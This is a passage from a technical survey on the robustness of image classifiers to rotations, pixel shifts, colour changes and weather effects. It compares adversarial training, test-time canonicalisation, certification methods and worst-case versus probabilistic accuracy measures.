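A spatial transformer network instead uses a small subnetwork to estimate how the image is positioned and try to straighten it before classification. On SVHN, this design had 36.68% grid accuracy after standard training and 79.28% after training on random rotations. With the same change in training, an equivariant transformer network, which uses coordinates in which a rotation becomes a simple shift, went from 13.15% to 84.21%. None of the specialised designs matched the ordinary network with a penalty, which reached at least 90% on SVHN. Yang and colleagues left open whether combining a specialised design with a penalty would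 do better than either alone.

### Training on colour shifts

The same training methods also improve robustness to colour shifts. Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG16 on the original CIFAR-10 images and copies randomly recoloured across the full hue and saturation ranges of their colour attack. Accuracy under the attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. The attack caused the retrained model to misclassify 23% of the images it labelled correctly without the attack, compared with 94% for the original model.

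This resembles the effect of random rotations on CIFAR-10, where augmentation cut the attack success rate from 97.0% to 34.6%. Random augmentation can evidently reduce attack success a lot on small images with ten classes, so its weak result on ImageNet isn't typical.

Hosseini and Poovendran warned that their retrained network was probably still vulnerable to kinds of change it had not been trained on. Training on every hue can also teach a model to ignore colour where colour matters, as happened with a robot that had to choose between a red ball and a blue one.

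### Training on composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues run their full composite attack during training, a method they call generalized adversarial training (GAT). For each batch of images, the attack chooses an order for the five transformations and pixel noise, then takes seven gradient steps on each. The model trains on the resulting images. Unlike the attack used for testing, the training attack doesn't stop at the first error, so it applies every operation.

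Training from scratch on so many changes was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a model already trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. The ImageNet version took about three days on 64 V100 graphics processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours. A ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 took 16 hours on eight processors when the changes were applied in random order, and 28 hours when the order was learned. The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-50.

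| Test | Standard | Norm-robust | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Rotation up to 10° | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Five transformations | 20.6% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| Five transformations and noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 20.9% |

GAT's accuracy under the five transformations is more than four times that of the norm-robust model, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is eight points lower. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar loss, of five to eight points, when they trained one model on both noise and movement.

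GAT does much better than the standard model under the combined attacks, but under rotation alone it gets 56.5% of images right, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The rotation search causes GAT to misclassify only 6.8% of the images it had right, against 12.2% for the standard model, but this doesn't make up the difference because GAT's clean accuracy is 16 points lower.

To find out how much the search contributes, Hsiung and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models on images with random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and angle, and used ordinary adversarial training for the pixel noise. The table shows WideResNet-34 models, including the norm-robust model that two of the others started from.

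| Training | Clean | Five transformations | Five transformations and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-robust starting model | 84.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Random changes, then noise training | 85.4% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| GAT, random order | 83.4% | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Random changes account for about two-thirds of the improvement under the five transformations. The search may account for less than the remaining third, because the program made the random changes only once, before training began. Drawing new ones in every round of training, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations, would probably have narrowed the gap between training with random changes and training with the search.

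The GAT figures for the transformations come from the same kind of gradient search that was used in training. This search can miss harmful hues, so 38.9% is an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. Training also pushes the model to do well on exactly the settings that this kind of search reaches, which is another reason to test the model with a fine grid over hue.

### Learned models of snow, fog and other conditions

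A program can rotate or recolour a photograph with a formula, but there is no formula for adding realistic snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained generative networks on unlabelled photographs to make such changes. They call the result a model of natural variation, written *G*(*x*, δ), where *x* is the photograph and δ is a set of numbers that controls the change. Putting it into the formula for adversarial training gives

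$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where Δ is the allowed range of settings. With *G*(*x*, δ) = *x* + δ and a limit on the size of δ, this becomes ordinary norm-bounded training. With a rotation as *G* and an angle as δ, it becomes training on the worst rotation.

Robey and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on parts of ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with effects such as snow, frost and contrast changes. They also combined models of two conditions and reused a model learned from one dataset to train a classifier on another.

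ImageNet-C is a fixed set of altered pictures, so the improvement is in average accuracy under those conditions. It doesn't show how the classifier would do if an attacker searched for the worst snowfall. The method also depends on the generative network. If *G* makes snow that looks wrong, the classifier won't learn to handle real snow, and if *G* never makes heavy snow, the classifier won't learn to handle heavy snow.

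### FoCAL: choosing the most typical view

FoCAL, the method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025), leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to undo the transformation. It makes several versions of the input image, scores each for how typical it looks, and passes only the most typical to the classifier. For a sideways photograph of a dog, that should be the upright version.

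The score, which they call energy, is lower for more typical pictures. It can draw on two existing models. One is CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption. If *s*꜀ is the match between the picture and the name of category *c*, the CLIP energy in the ImageNet tests is

$$E=\mathrm{mean}_c\,(s_c)-0.5\,\max_c\,(s_c)$$

Suppose an upright picture has match scores of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10 with three categories, and the same picture on its side has scores of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15. Both have a mean of 0.17, but the upright picture has an energy of 0.02 and the sideways one 0.07. FoCAL picks the upright picture because its energy is lower, which reflects its much stronger match with one category than with the others.

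The other model is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The program adds noise to the picture and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise, since its errors tend to be smaller on typical pictures. In one comparison, CLIP energy alone found the correct orientation 68.9% of the time, while the two energies together found it 89.5% of the time. The ImageNet tests used only CLIP energy, to save time.

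Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by a random multiple of 45° and used FoCAL to select one of the eight possible orientations. The last column shows the accuracy when the program is given the correct angle.

| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, with FoCAL | Rotated, alone | Rotated, with FoCAL | Rotated, angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
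| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |

FoCAL recovers most of the accuracy lost to rotation, but it sometimes turns an upright photograph the wrong way, so it raises overall accuracy only when enough pictures are rotated. These figures imply that the threshold is about 19% of pictures for CLIP and about 35% for ResNet-50, if the rotated pictures are spread evenly over the other seven orientations. A quick check for whether a picture is already upright could reduce the errors on upright pictures. In an early experiment, comparing a picture's energy with that of copies rotated 90° in each direction identified upright images with 95% accuracy.

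FoCAL also beat simple averaging over rotated copies. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by random multiples of 45°, CLIP had 65.4% accuracy alone, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with FoCAL.

Singhal and colleagues tested colour changes by multiplying the red, green and blue values by separate factors, which imitates coloured light better than a hue shift does. FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average, and by nearly 15 points for the largest shifts. Its average gain for contrast changes was 4.1 points.

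These gains require extra computation each time the model runs. Choosing among eight rotations took 0.47 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Correcting colour took 35 trials and 5.2 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car or robot.

### FoCAL against an attacker

If an attacker can only rotate a photograph by multiples of 45°, FoCAL's worst-case accuracy equals its average accuracy over those rotations, ignoring cropping and blur. FoCAL generates eight candidates by rotating the input in 45° steps, so a photograph and its rotated copy produce the same eight. It therefore picks the same candidate for both, and the classifier gives the same answer.

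This argument fails for the usual test range. A photograph turned by 20° has a different set of eight candidates from the upright original, and FoCAL can at best choose one that still tilts by 20°. For colour, FoCAL tries only a few dozen corrections and may miss the most typical one. An attacker could search for starting colours that lead FoCAL to a bad correction.

No one appears to have published a test of FoCAL against a search designed to account for the defence. The results above use random rotations and colours, so they measure average accuracy. A basic worst-case test would run FoCAL and the classifier together at all 775 points of the rotation and translation grid, and count an image as correct only if the final answer is right every time. At 0.47 seconds per grid point, this would take about six minutes per image, or around 100 hours for 1,000 images on the same graphics card.

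A harder test would add pixel noise chosen so that a sideways view gets a more typical energy score than the upright one. Neural networks compute the energy score, and ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such noise, so this attack would probably succeed often unless those networks had adversarial training too.

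## Proving that no transformation in a range fools the model

A search that finds no error doesn't prove that none exists, because the model may still fail between the tested settings. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° would leave gaps. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, because there are finitely many and trying them all amounts to a proof. On small CIFAR-10 networks, this took less than 1.5 seconds.

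A proof for rotations or colour shifts must also cover the transformations between the tested points. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a method can guarantee a correct answer over the whole range. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while a search gives an upper bound.

### A limit on how fast the margin can change

The margin *m* is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other category. The model is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose someone has proved that, for any two angles in the range,

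$$|m(\theta_1)-m(\theta_2)|\le L\,|\theta_1-\theta_2|$$

The number *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the margin can change as the image turns. Suppose *L* is 0.2 per degree and a tester has run the model at every whole degree from −30° to 30°. Every angle in the range is within half a degree of a tested one, so the margin can fall at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 below its value at the nearest tested angle. If the margin is above 0.1 at all 61 tested angles, it is positive across the whole range, so no rotation in the range fools the model.

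If the margin at 7° is only 0.06, the tester can try angles half a degree apart near 7°, which lowers the required margin there to 0.05.

A useful value of *L* is hard to prove. Finding the smallest valid constant for a neural network is NP-hard (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*), so no known method does it quickly for every network. The constant also becomes extremely large for deep networks (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*). If the best provable value were 200 per degree, a required margin of 0.1 would mean testing angles 0.001° apart, or 60,001 versions of every image.

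### Bounding the pixels that a rotation can produce

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that applies the Lipschitz argument to the pixels instead of the network. The rate at which a pixel changes as the image rotates depends only on the image and the interpolation, so a program can bound it fairly tightly. DeepG splits the range of angles into small intervals and, for each pixel and interval, finds two straight lines that bound the pixel's value from above and below.

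Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of an MNIST digit, for rotations φ between 0 and 0.79 radians (45°).

1. Sample some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Fit a line as close as possible below these samples. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples. The pixel could still dip below it at an angle between them.
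3. Use a Lipschitz bound to limit the dip. Here the pixel never falls more than 0.10 below the line.
4. Lower the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. It now holds at every angle in the interval.

The same steps give a line above the pixel's values. A second program, the verifier, carries these bounds through the network layer by layer to find the lowest score the correct category could get and the highest score each other category could get. If the correct category's lowest score is above every other category's highest score, the model is right throughout the interval.

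The lines help because they describe how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as the image turns, while another falls from 0.6 to 0.4 at the same rate. Their sum is always 1, but separate limits on each pixel would allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30°, separate limits certified only 7.1% of the images the network had classified correctly, while DeepG certified 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, the figures were 28.4% and 87.8%.

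When DeepG can't certify an image, the model may still be robust on it, because the bounds include images that no rotation produces. In the CIFAR-10 test, random rotations fooled the network on 10.8% of the correctly classified images, which left 1.4% undecided. In the MNIST test, random rotations found no errors, so 12.2% remained undecided.

This kind of verifier works much better on narrow intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when it certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of them. Blending a 1 tilted to the left with a 1 tilted to the right gives something like an X, so the verifier may be unable to certify a wide range of angles as one set.

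Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, tested different interval sizes on MNIST with rotations of up to 30°. Intervals of 6° gave a certified accuracy of 86%, and intervals of 1° gave 98%, equal to the network's clean accuracy. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead replaces DeepG's straight lines with bent ones that fit the pixel values more closely. This gave 91% with 6° intervals but took 28.3 seconds per image.

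Cohen and colleagues' own system, Super-DeepG, is fast enough to use narrow intervals. They showed that the best line below the samples always touches at least one of them. The program can therefore try each sample with a simple formula, for all pixels at once, instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. On MNIST, with 1° intervals, Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG, though part of the speedup came from using a graphics card instead of an ordinary processor. It also certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 5°, in 3.7 seconds each.

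A proof that no transformation in a range fools the model gives certainty, but it requires full access to the network and covers only the exact rotation formula and interpolation used in the proof.

Pixel-noise training makes such proofs easier, though it barely improves robustness to movement. Balunović and colleagues trained MNIST networks in several ways and tested them on shifts of up to two pixels in each direction.

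| Training | Fooled by random shifts | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Pixel noise (PGD) | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Random shifts and pixel noise | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Noise training alone left the network almost as easy to fool as before. Adding it to random shifts raised the certified share by 30 points, even though the random search had found few errors left to remove. This is probably because the gap between the upper and lower lines acts like noise in each pixel, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

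### Randomised smoothing and the problem with rotation

Randomised smoothing turns test-time voting into a guarantee. The smoothed classifier returns the network's most common answer over many randomly altered copies of the picture. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the mix of copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. With normally distributed pixel noise of standard deviation σ, no pixel change with an ℓ2 norm below *R* can alter the answer, where

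$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here *p*_A is a lower limit on the winning category's share of the vote, *p*_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to transformations by randomising their parameters instead of the pixels. This works directly when two transformations in a row equal a single one of the same kind. Two Gaussian blurs, for example, equal one blur whose squared width is the sum of theirs. Rotation doesn't meet this condition because each turn interpolates the pixels again, so turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different image from turning it by 30° once.

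Li and colleagues therefore certify rotation in three steps.

1. Make many closely spaced rotated copies of the image, covering the whole range.
2. Smooth the classifier with pixel noise, and calculate the radius *R* for each copy.
3. Prove that every rotation in between is closer to one of the copies than the smallest *R*.

In effect, this covers the curve of rotated images with small norm balls. The third step uses a Lipschitz bound on the pixel distance, calculated from how far each pixel is from the centre and how much contrast it passes over. This step doesn't run the network, so the program can check many more angles than in the second step.

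The copies have to be very close together. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5 and up to 10,000 noisy runs per copy. Even if all 10,000 runs agree, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that *p*_A is at least about 0.9993, which makes *R* about 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by about 1/255.

On ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30°, the certified accuracy was 30.4%. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. Under Li and colleagues' strongest attacks, the smoothed model kept 37.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 37.0%, so smoothing provided a guarantee but barely improved measured robustness.

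Changing brightness doesn't involve interpolation, and the results are much better. For changes of up to 40%, certified accuracy was 70.0% and clean accuracy was 72.2%, while attacks reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 18.4%.

The vote shares come from sampling, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each answer. Li and colleagues also blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so their test excludes the corners, which cause problems in other rotation tests.

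### Certificates for hue and saturation

Colour shifts are easier to certify than rotations because every pixel stays in place. Mohapatra and colleagues write the colour change as extra layers in front of the network, so that a standard verifier's only input is the size of the shift. This suits hue well because, as the hue turns, each colour component either stays constant or changes linearly, which common network layers can reproduce exactly.

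The table shows the average shift they could certify and the average smallest shift that a grid search found to fool the network.

| Change | Network | Certified | Fooled by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 108° | 118° |
| Hue | Traffic signs, fully connected | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation, added | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Saturation, added | Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.44 | 0.44 |
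| Rotation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| Rotation | Traffic signs, fully connected | 31.5° | 33.4° |

For hue and saturation, the range proved safe extends almost to the shifts where the search finds failures, which leaves little room for undiscovered ones. For rotation on CIFAR-10, a gap of about 20° remains undecided. The figures are for small networks. They also cover only one randomly chosen wrong category per image, so the range proved safe against every wrong category would be smaller.

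Kumar and colleagues use smoothing to protect a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Their classifier first rotates the hue of each picture by a random angle, with all angles equally likely. If someone has already shifted the hue by 70°, the total shift is still equally likely to be any angle, so the earlier shift doesn't change average accuracy, and the guarantee is the same for every hue shift. For saturation and brightness, the guaranteed accuracy falls as the changes get larger. A certificate for the whole dataset takes about 25 seconds to calculate and holds with 99.9% confidence.

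This guarantee covers only average accuracy. Taking the most common answer over the whole hue wheel would extend it to individual images, since every recoloured version of an image would then get the same answer. Such a classifier ignores overall hue by design, so it suits only tasks where overall hue doesn't matter.

### Global search with an estimated limit

GeoRobust, Wang and colleagues' system, needs only the network's outputs. It treats the whole range of parameters as one box and runs the model at the centre. It then divides the box into thirds, tests the new centres, and keeps dividing the boxes that are large or have low margins. If the network has a finite Lipschitz constant *L*, the search eventually gets as close as desired to the worst setting, even if *L* is unknown. The number of rounds can grow as (*L*/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the allowed error in the margin and *n* is the number of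 parameters. Halving the allowed error can therefore double the number of rounds for one parameter and multiply it by 16 for four.

In practice, Wang and colleagues stop the search early and estimate how low the margin could go. They multiply the steepest slope observed so far by the distance from the centre to the edge of the box with the lowest margin found, then subtract the product from that margin. If the result is positive, they count the image as verified.

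This isn't a proof, because the true slope may be steeper than any the search has observed. If the margin dips sharply between 7.2° and 7.4° and the search tests no angle in that range, the estimate misses both the dip and its slope. Engstrom and colleagues found scattered failures like this on ImageNet.

A grid search gives a rough check on these estimates. With rotation, shifts and scaling combined, GeoRobust counted 46% of images as verified for a ResNet-50, at 4.5 seconds per image. A grid search over 100,000 versions took 251 seconds and also found no error on 46%. With only rotation and shifts, GeoRobust again counted 46% as verified, while a grid search that took seven times as long found no error on 49%.

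Wang and colleagues also ran the combined search on 18 ImageNet classifiers and reported accuracy under the worst transformations it found. A ResNet-50 had 54.0% accuracy, but GeoRobust verified only 31.1% of images, so its estimate can be far from the accuracy under attack. The same attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 75.0% to 30.6%, and that of the ordinary version from 73.6% to 28.2%. This is further evidence that training against pixel noise gives little protection against movement.

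The next table compares the main rotation results. The running times come from different machines.

| Method | Model and dataset | Range | Clean | Certified or verified | Time per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | small network, CIFAR-10 | 10° | 74.0% | 65.0% | 2,390 s | certain |
| Super-DeepG | same network | 10° | 74.0% | 65.0% | 1.9 s | certain |
| DeepG | ResNet-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 2° | 83.8% | 76.3% | 528 s | certain |
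| TSS | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10° | 83.2% | 70.6% | usually under 200 s | 99.9% confidence |
| TSS | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | usually under 200 s | 99.9% confidence |
| TSS | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 200 to 2,000 s | 99.9% confidence |
| GeoRobust | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20° | 74% | 58% | 2.4 s | estimate |
| GeoRobust | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20°, with 10% shifts and scaling | 74% | 46% | 4.5 s | estimate |

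Certificates are most informative alongside a strong search on the same model. For the TSS model on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, certified accuracy is 70.6% and accuracy under attack is 76.4%, so the true worst-case accuracy is almost certainly between the two. GeoRobust's figure for the released model, 74.8%, is within that interval.

### Compared with certificates for norm balls

A transformation with few parameters is much easier to verify piece by piece. A verifier can split a 60° range of rotations into 60 one-degree intervals and check each separately, whereas halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 norm ball would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

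A rotation changes pixels a lot and in a complicated way. An ℓ∞ norm ball is a set of simple limits on pixel values, which a verifier can use directly. For rotations, the verifier first has to enclose the curve of possible images in a simpler shape, which also includes images that no rotation could produce. For this reason, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* describes the geometric problem as intrinsically much harder.

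Converting a transformation into a norm-style limit loses the advantage of the transformation's few parameters. When Mohapatra and colleagues replaced a hue shift with separate limits on each pixel, the certified shift for their convolutional CIFAR-10 network fell from 108° to less than 3°.

Some certificates cover combined changes. Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and pixel noise with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05. This is only about four percentage points lower than for rotation alone, but the noise limit is tiny for an ImageNet image. No published certificate appears to cover rotation, hue and saturation together, as the composite attacks do.

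## From a worst-case score to failures in use

An image fails a worst-case test if even one permitted change makes the model wrong. The score doesn't depend on how many other changes also cause errors, or on how often a real camera produces such changes. Of two models with the same very poor score, one may therefore hardly ever make a mistake that its users see, while the other makes one every few minutes.

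### Worst-case, average and probabilistic robustness

Suppose that the changes an image meets in use follow a probability distribution *r*, such as the spread of tilts from a hand-held camera. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, the chance that a change drawn from *r* makes the model *f* wrong is

$$p(x)=P_{\varphi\sim r}\big[f(T(x;\varphi))\neq y\big]$$

A tester can then score the model in three ways:

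$$A_{\text{average}}=1-\mathbb{E}\,[p(x)]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}}=P\big[f(T(x;\varphi))=y\ \text{ for every }\varphi\in\Phi\big]$$

$$A_{\rho}=P\big[p(x)\le\rho\big]$$

A test with one random change per image estimates average accuracy. Worst-case accuracy depends only on the range Φ, not on how likely each setting is. The last formula gives probabilistic accuracy, which counts an image as correct if at most a share ρ of the changes fool the model. It follows *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), where the goal was for models to withstand most changes rather than all.

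For four images on which 0%, 0.5%, 4% and 60% of the changes fool the model, average accuracy is 84% and worst-case accuracy is 25%. Probabilistic accuracy is 50% with a tolerance of 1%, and 75% with a tolerance of 5%.

Setting ρ to zero doesn't quite give the worst case. If a model fails on an image only at exactly 7.3°, an angle drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being 7.3°, so the image passes with ρ = 0 but fails a worst-case test.

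Robey and colleagues train on the lowest value that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the possible changes, rather than on the highest loss over all of them. Suppose the loss is 0.2 under 97 of 100 equally likely changes and 3.0 under the other three. With ρ = 1%, the model trains on the loss of 3.0, as in adversarial training, while with ρ = 5%, it trains on 0.2 and ignores the three bad changes. The idea is that a few rare changes cause most of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this method beat its rivals by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99% of the changes in an ℓ∞ norm ball.

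Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had already proposed a sliding scale between the two extremes. It raises the loss to a power *q*, averages over the changes, and takes the *q*-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim r}\big[L^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

If 99 of 100 changes give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 5, the result is 0.15 for *q* = 1, 0.51 for *q* = 2 and 3.2 for *q* = 10, and it approaches 5 as *q* grows. Robey and colleagues object that this quantity is hard to compute during training and that *q* is not clearly related to how robust the finished model is. A tolerance of 1% is also easier than a value of *q* to explain to whoever must approve the system.

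Average and probabilistic accuracy both require a distribution, and testers often don't have one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for that situation.

### A camera that tilts

Suppose the tilt of a phone camera is normally distributed with mean 0° and standard deviation 3°. Model A misclassifies every picture with a tilt between 20° and 22° and is right at all other angles. Model B misclassifies every picture with a tilt between 1° and 2°. A thorough search from −30° to 30° gives both models a worst-case accuracy of zero.

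| | Model A, wrong from 20° to 22° | Model B, wrong from 1° to 2° |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy, up to 30° either way | 0% | 0% |
| Average accuracy, all tilts up to 30° equally likely | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Failure rate with the phone camera | about 1 in 77 billion | 11.7% |

Model A fails only when the tilt is more than 6.6 standard deviations from level, while model B fails on about one picture in nine. Yet model B scores higher on the random test with equally likely tilts, because the range of tilts where it fails is half as wide as model A's. Probabilistic accuracy has the same problem. With a tolerance of 2% and equally likely tilts, every image passes for model B and fails for model A. With the camera's own distribution of tilts, the results are reversed.

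The estimate for model A is accurate only if the normal distribution describes large tilts well. Suppose that 1% of pictures come from people who hold the phone at any angle from −30° to 30°. Model A then fails on about one picture in 3,000, millions of times the estimated rate. Model B's failure rate hardly changes, at 11.6%. A few hundred measured tilts would be enough to estimate how often model B fails, but not how often model A does.

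### The share of transformations that fool a model

Real models fall between these two extremes. In the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, most images were misclassified at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority were misclassified at many. On MNIST, 74% of the digits that the standard model had classified correctly were misclassified at one or more points, but only about 10% at a fifth of the points or more. So about six in seven of the digits that failed the worst-case test were still classified correctly at more than four-fifths of the points.

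The model classifies some images correctly when they are unchanged but misclassifies them under at least one transformation on the grid. For all three datasets, the accuracy figures from the same experiments give a rough estimate of the average share of transformations that fooled the model on these images. The estimate is the accuracy lost to one random transformation divided by the share of such images, assuming that the whole loss came from them.

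| Standard model | Correct unchanged, wrong somewhere on the grid | Accuracy lost to one random transformation | Average share of fooling transformations on those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.3% | 5.1 points | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 31.7 points | 35% |
| ImageNet | 44.5% | 12.6 points | 28% |

The true shares are probably a little higher, because the transformations also lead the model to classify correctly some images it first got wrong, which hides part of the loss. Either way, a low worst-case score is mostly due to a few unusual angles for handwritten digits, but not for colour photographs.

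The same study includes two real ImageNet models with nearly equal worst-case accuracy on the grid, a standard network and one trained with random rotations and shifts. The augmented network was five points more accurate than the standard one when each photograph was randomly transformed once, but ten points less accurate on unchanged photographs. If the transformed photographs in use are rotated and shifted as strongly as those in the test, the augmented network is the better choice only when they make up more than about two-thirds of the total.

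Unlike harmful rotations, harmful pixel changes make up a tiny part of the norm ball. Suppose that all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, and that each pixel value moves by the full budget, changing the loss by one unit. If every move has the most harmful sign, the loss rises by 3,072 units. If the signs are random, the moves mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about √3,072, or 55 units, in either direction. Camera noise doesn't depend on the gradient's signs, so it is very unlikely to reproduce a norm-bounded attack by accident, whereas a photographer can easily tilt the camera by 7°. A bad worst-case score for rotation is therefore better evidence of trouble in ordinary use than a bad score under AutoAttack.

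### Shifts of one pixel

A one-pixel shift is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, because people can't see it and no hand-held camera is steady enough to prevent it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks of the time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They shifted each photograph by one pixel and recorded how often the network's answer changed. They used a fixed shift and did not search for a harmful one.

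The often-quoted figure of 30% is the top of the range. It comes from shrinking the photograph to about 100 pixels and moving it by one pixel inside a 224-pixel frame. With a black frame, the answer changed between 11% and 29% of the time for VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Moving an ordinary cropping window across the photograph instead changed the answer between 5% and 14% of the time. In the cropping test, the ResNet-50 from one software package changed its answer 6% of the time, and the ResNet-50 from another did so 14% of the time.

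According to Azulay and Weiss, this happens partly because augmentation teaches networks to ignore small shifts only in pictures that resemble their training images. ImageNet photographs usually show their subject large and near the centre, so a small picture in a black frame does not resemble them. A wide-angle security camera that shows people as small figures near the edge might cause similar failures.

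Shifman and Weiss repeated the experiment in 2024 with larger and newer models. They examined both the final label and the representation, the list of numbers the network computes before choosing a label. To decide whether a one-pixel shift changed the representation enough to matter, they used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category, and checked whether the shift led to a different picture.

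| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Closest picture changes, random shift | Closest picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The headline figure of about 40% for OpenCLIP and DINOv2 is the worst-case result for the closest picture. This measure is demanding because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the original, and a switch between them needn't affect any label. The 2.4% and 5.6% in the first column are closer to what users would notice in a system that sorts photographs into categories, while the 15.2% and 18.0% are more relevant to one that searches for matching pictures.

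Even a 2.4% rate of label changes can be a nuisance in video. If the picture moved by one pixel between frames, at 30 frames a second, DINOv2 would change its label about once every 1.4 seconds on average. The changes would probably cluster in scenes where the model's top labels have similar scores, so the label would be stable in most scenes and keep changing in a few.

The last row of the table shows Shifman and Weiss's remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It scores every possible crop of the picture, picks the highest-scoring crop (which must also beat its eight neighbours), and passes only that crop to the network. A picture and its shifted copy contain almost the same crops, so the program usually picks the same one from both. The score can be arbitrary, such as a comparison of each crop with a fixed pattern of random numbers, as long as identical crops get identical scores.

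Suppose there are 40 possible crop positions in each row and column. Shifting the picture one pixel sideways removes one column of crops and adds another, so the original and shifted pictures share 39 of the 41 columns. If every crop is equally likely to have the highest score, the program picks the same crop from both pictures with probability 39/41, or about 95%. When it picks different crops, the network may still give them the same label.

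Crop selection needs no retraining and lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 84.1% to 82.4%. It helps less with larger shifts, because the original and shifted images then share fewer crops. The worst shift of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label on 10.6% of images with crop selection and 15.8% without it.

### Fixed changes in vision-language models

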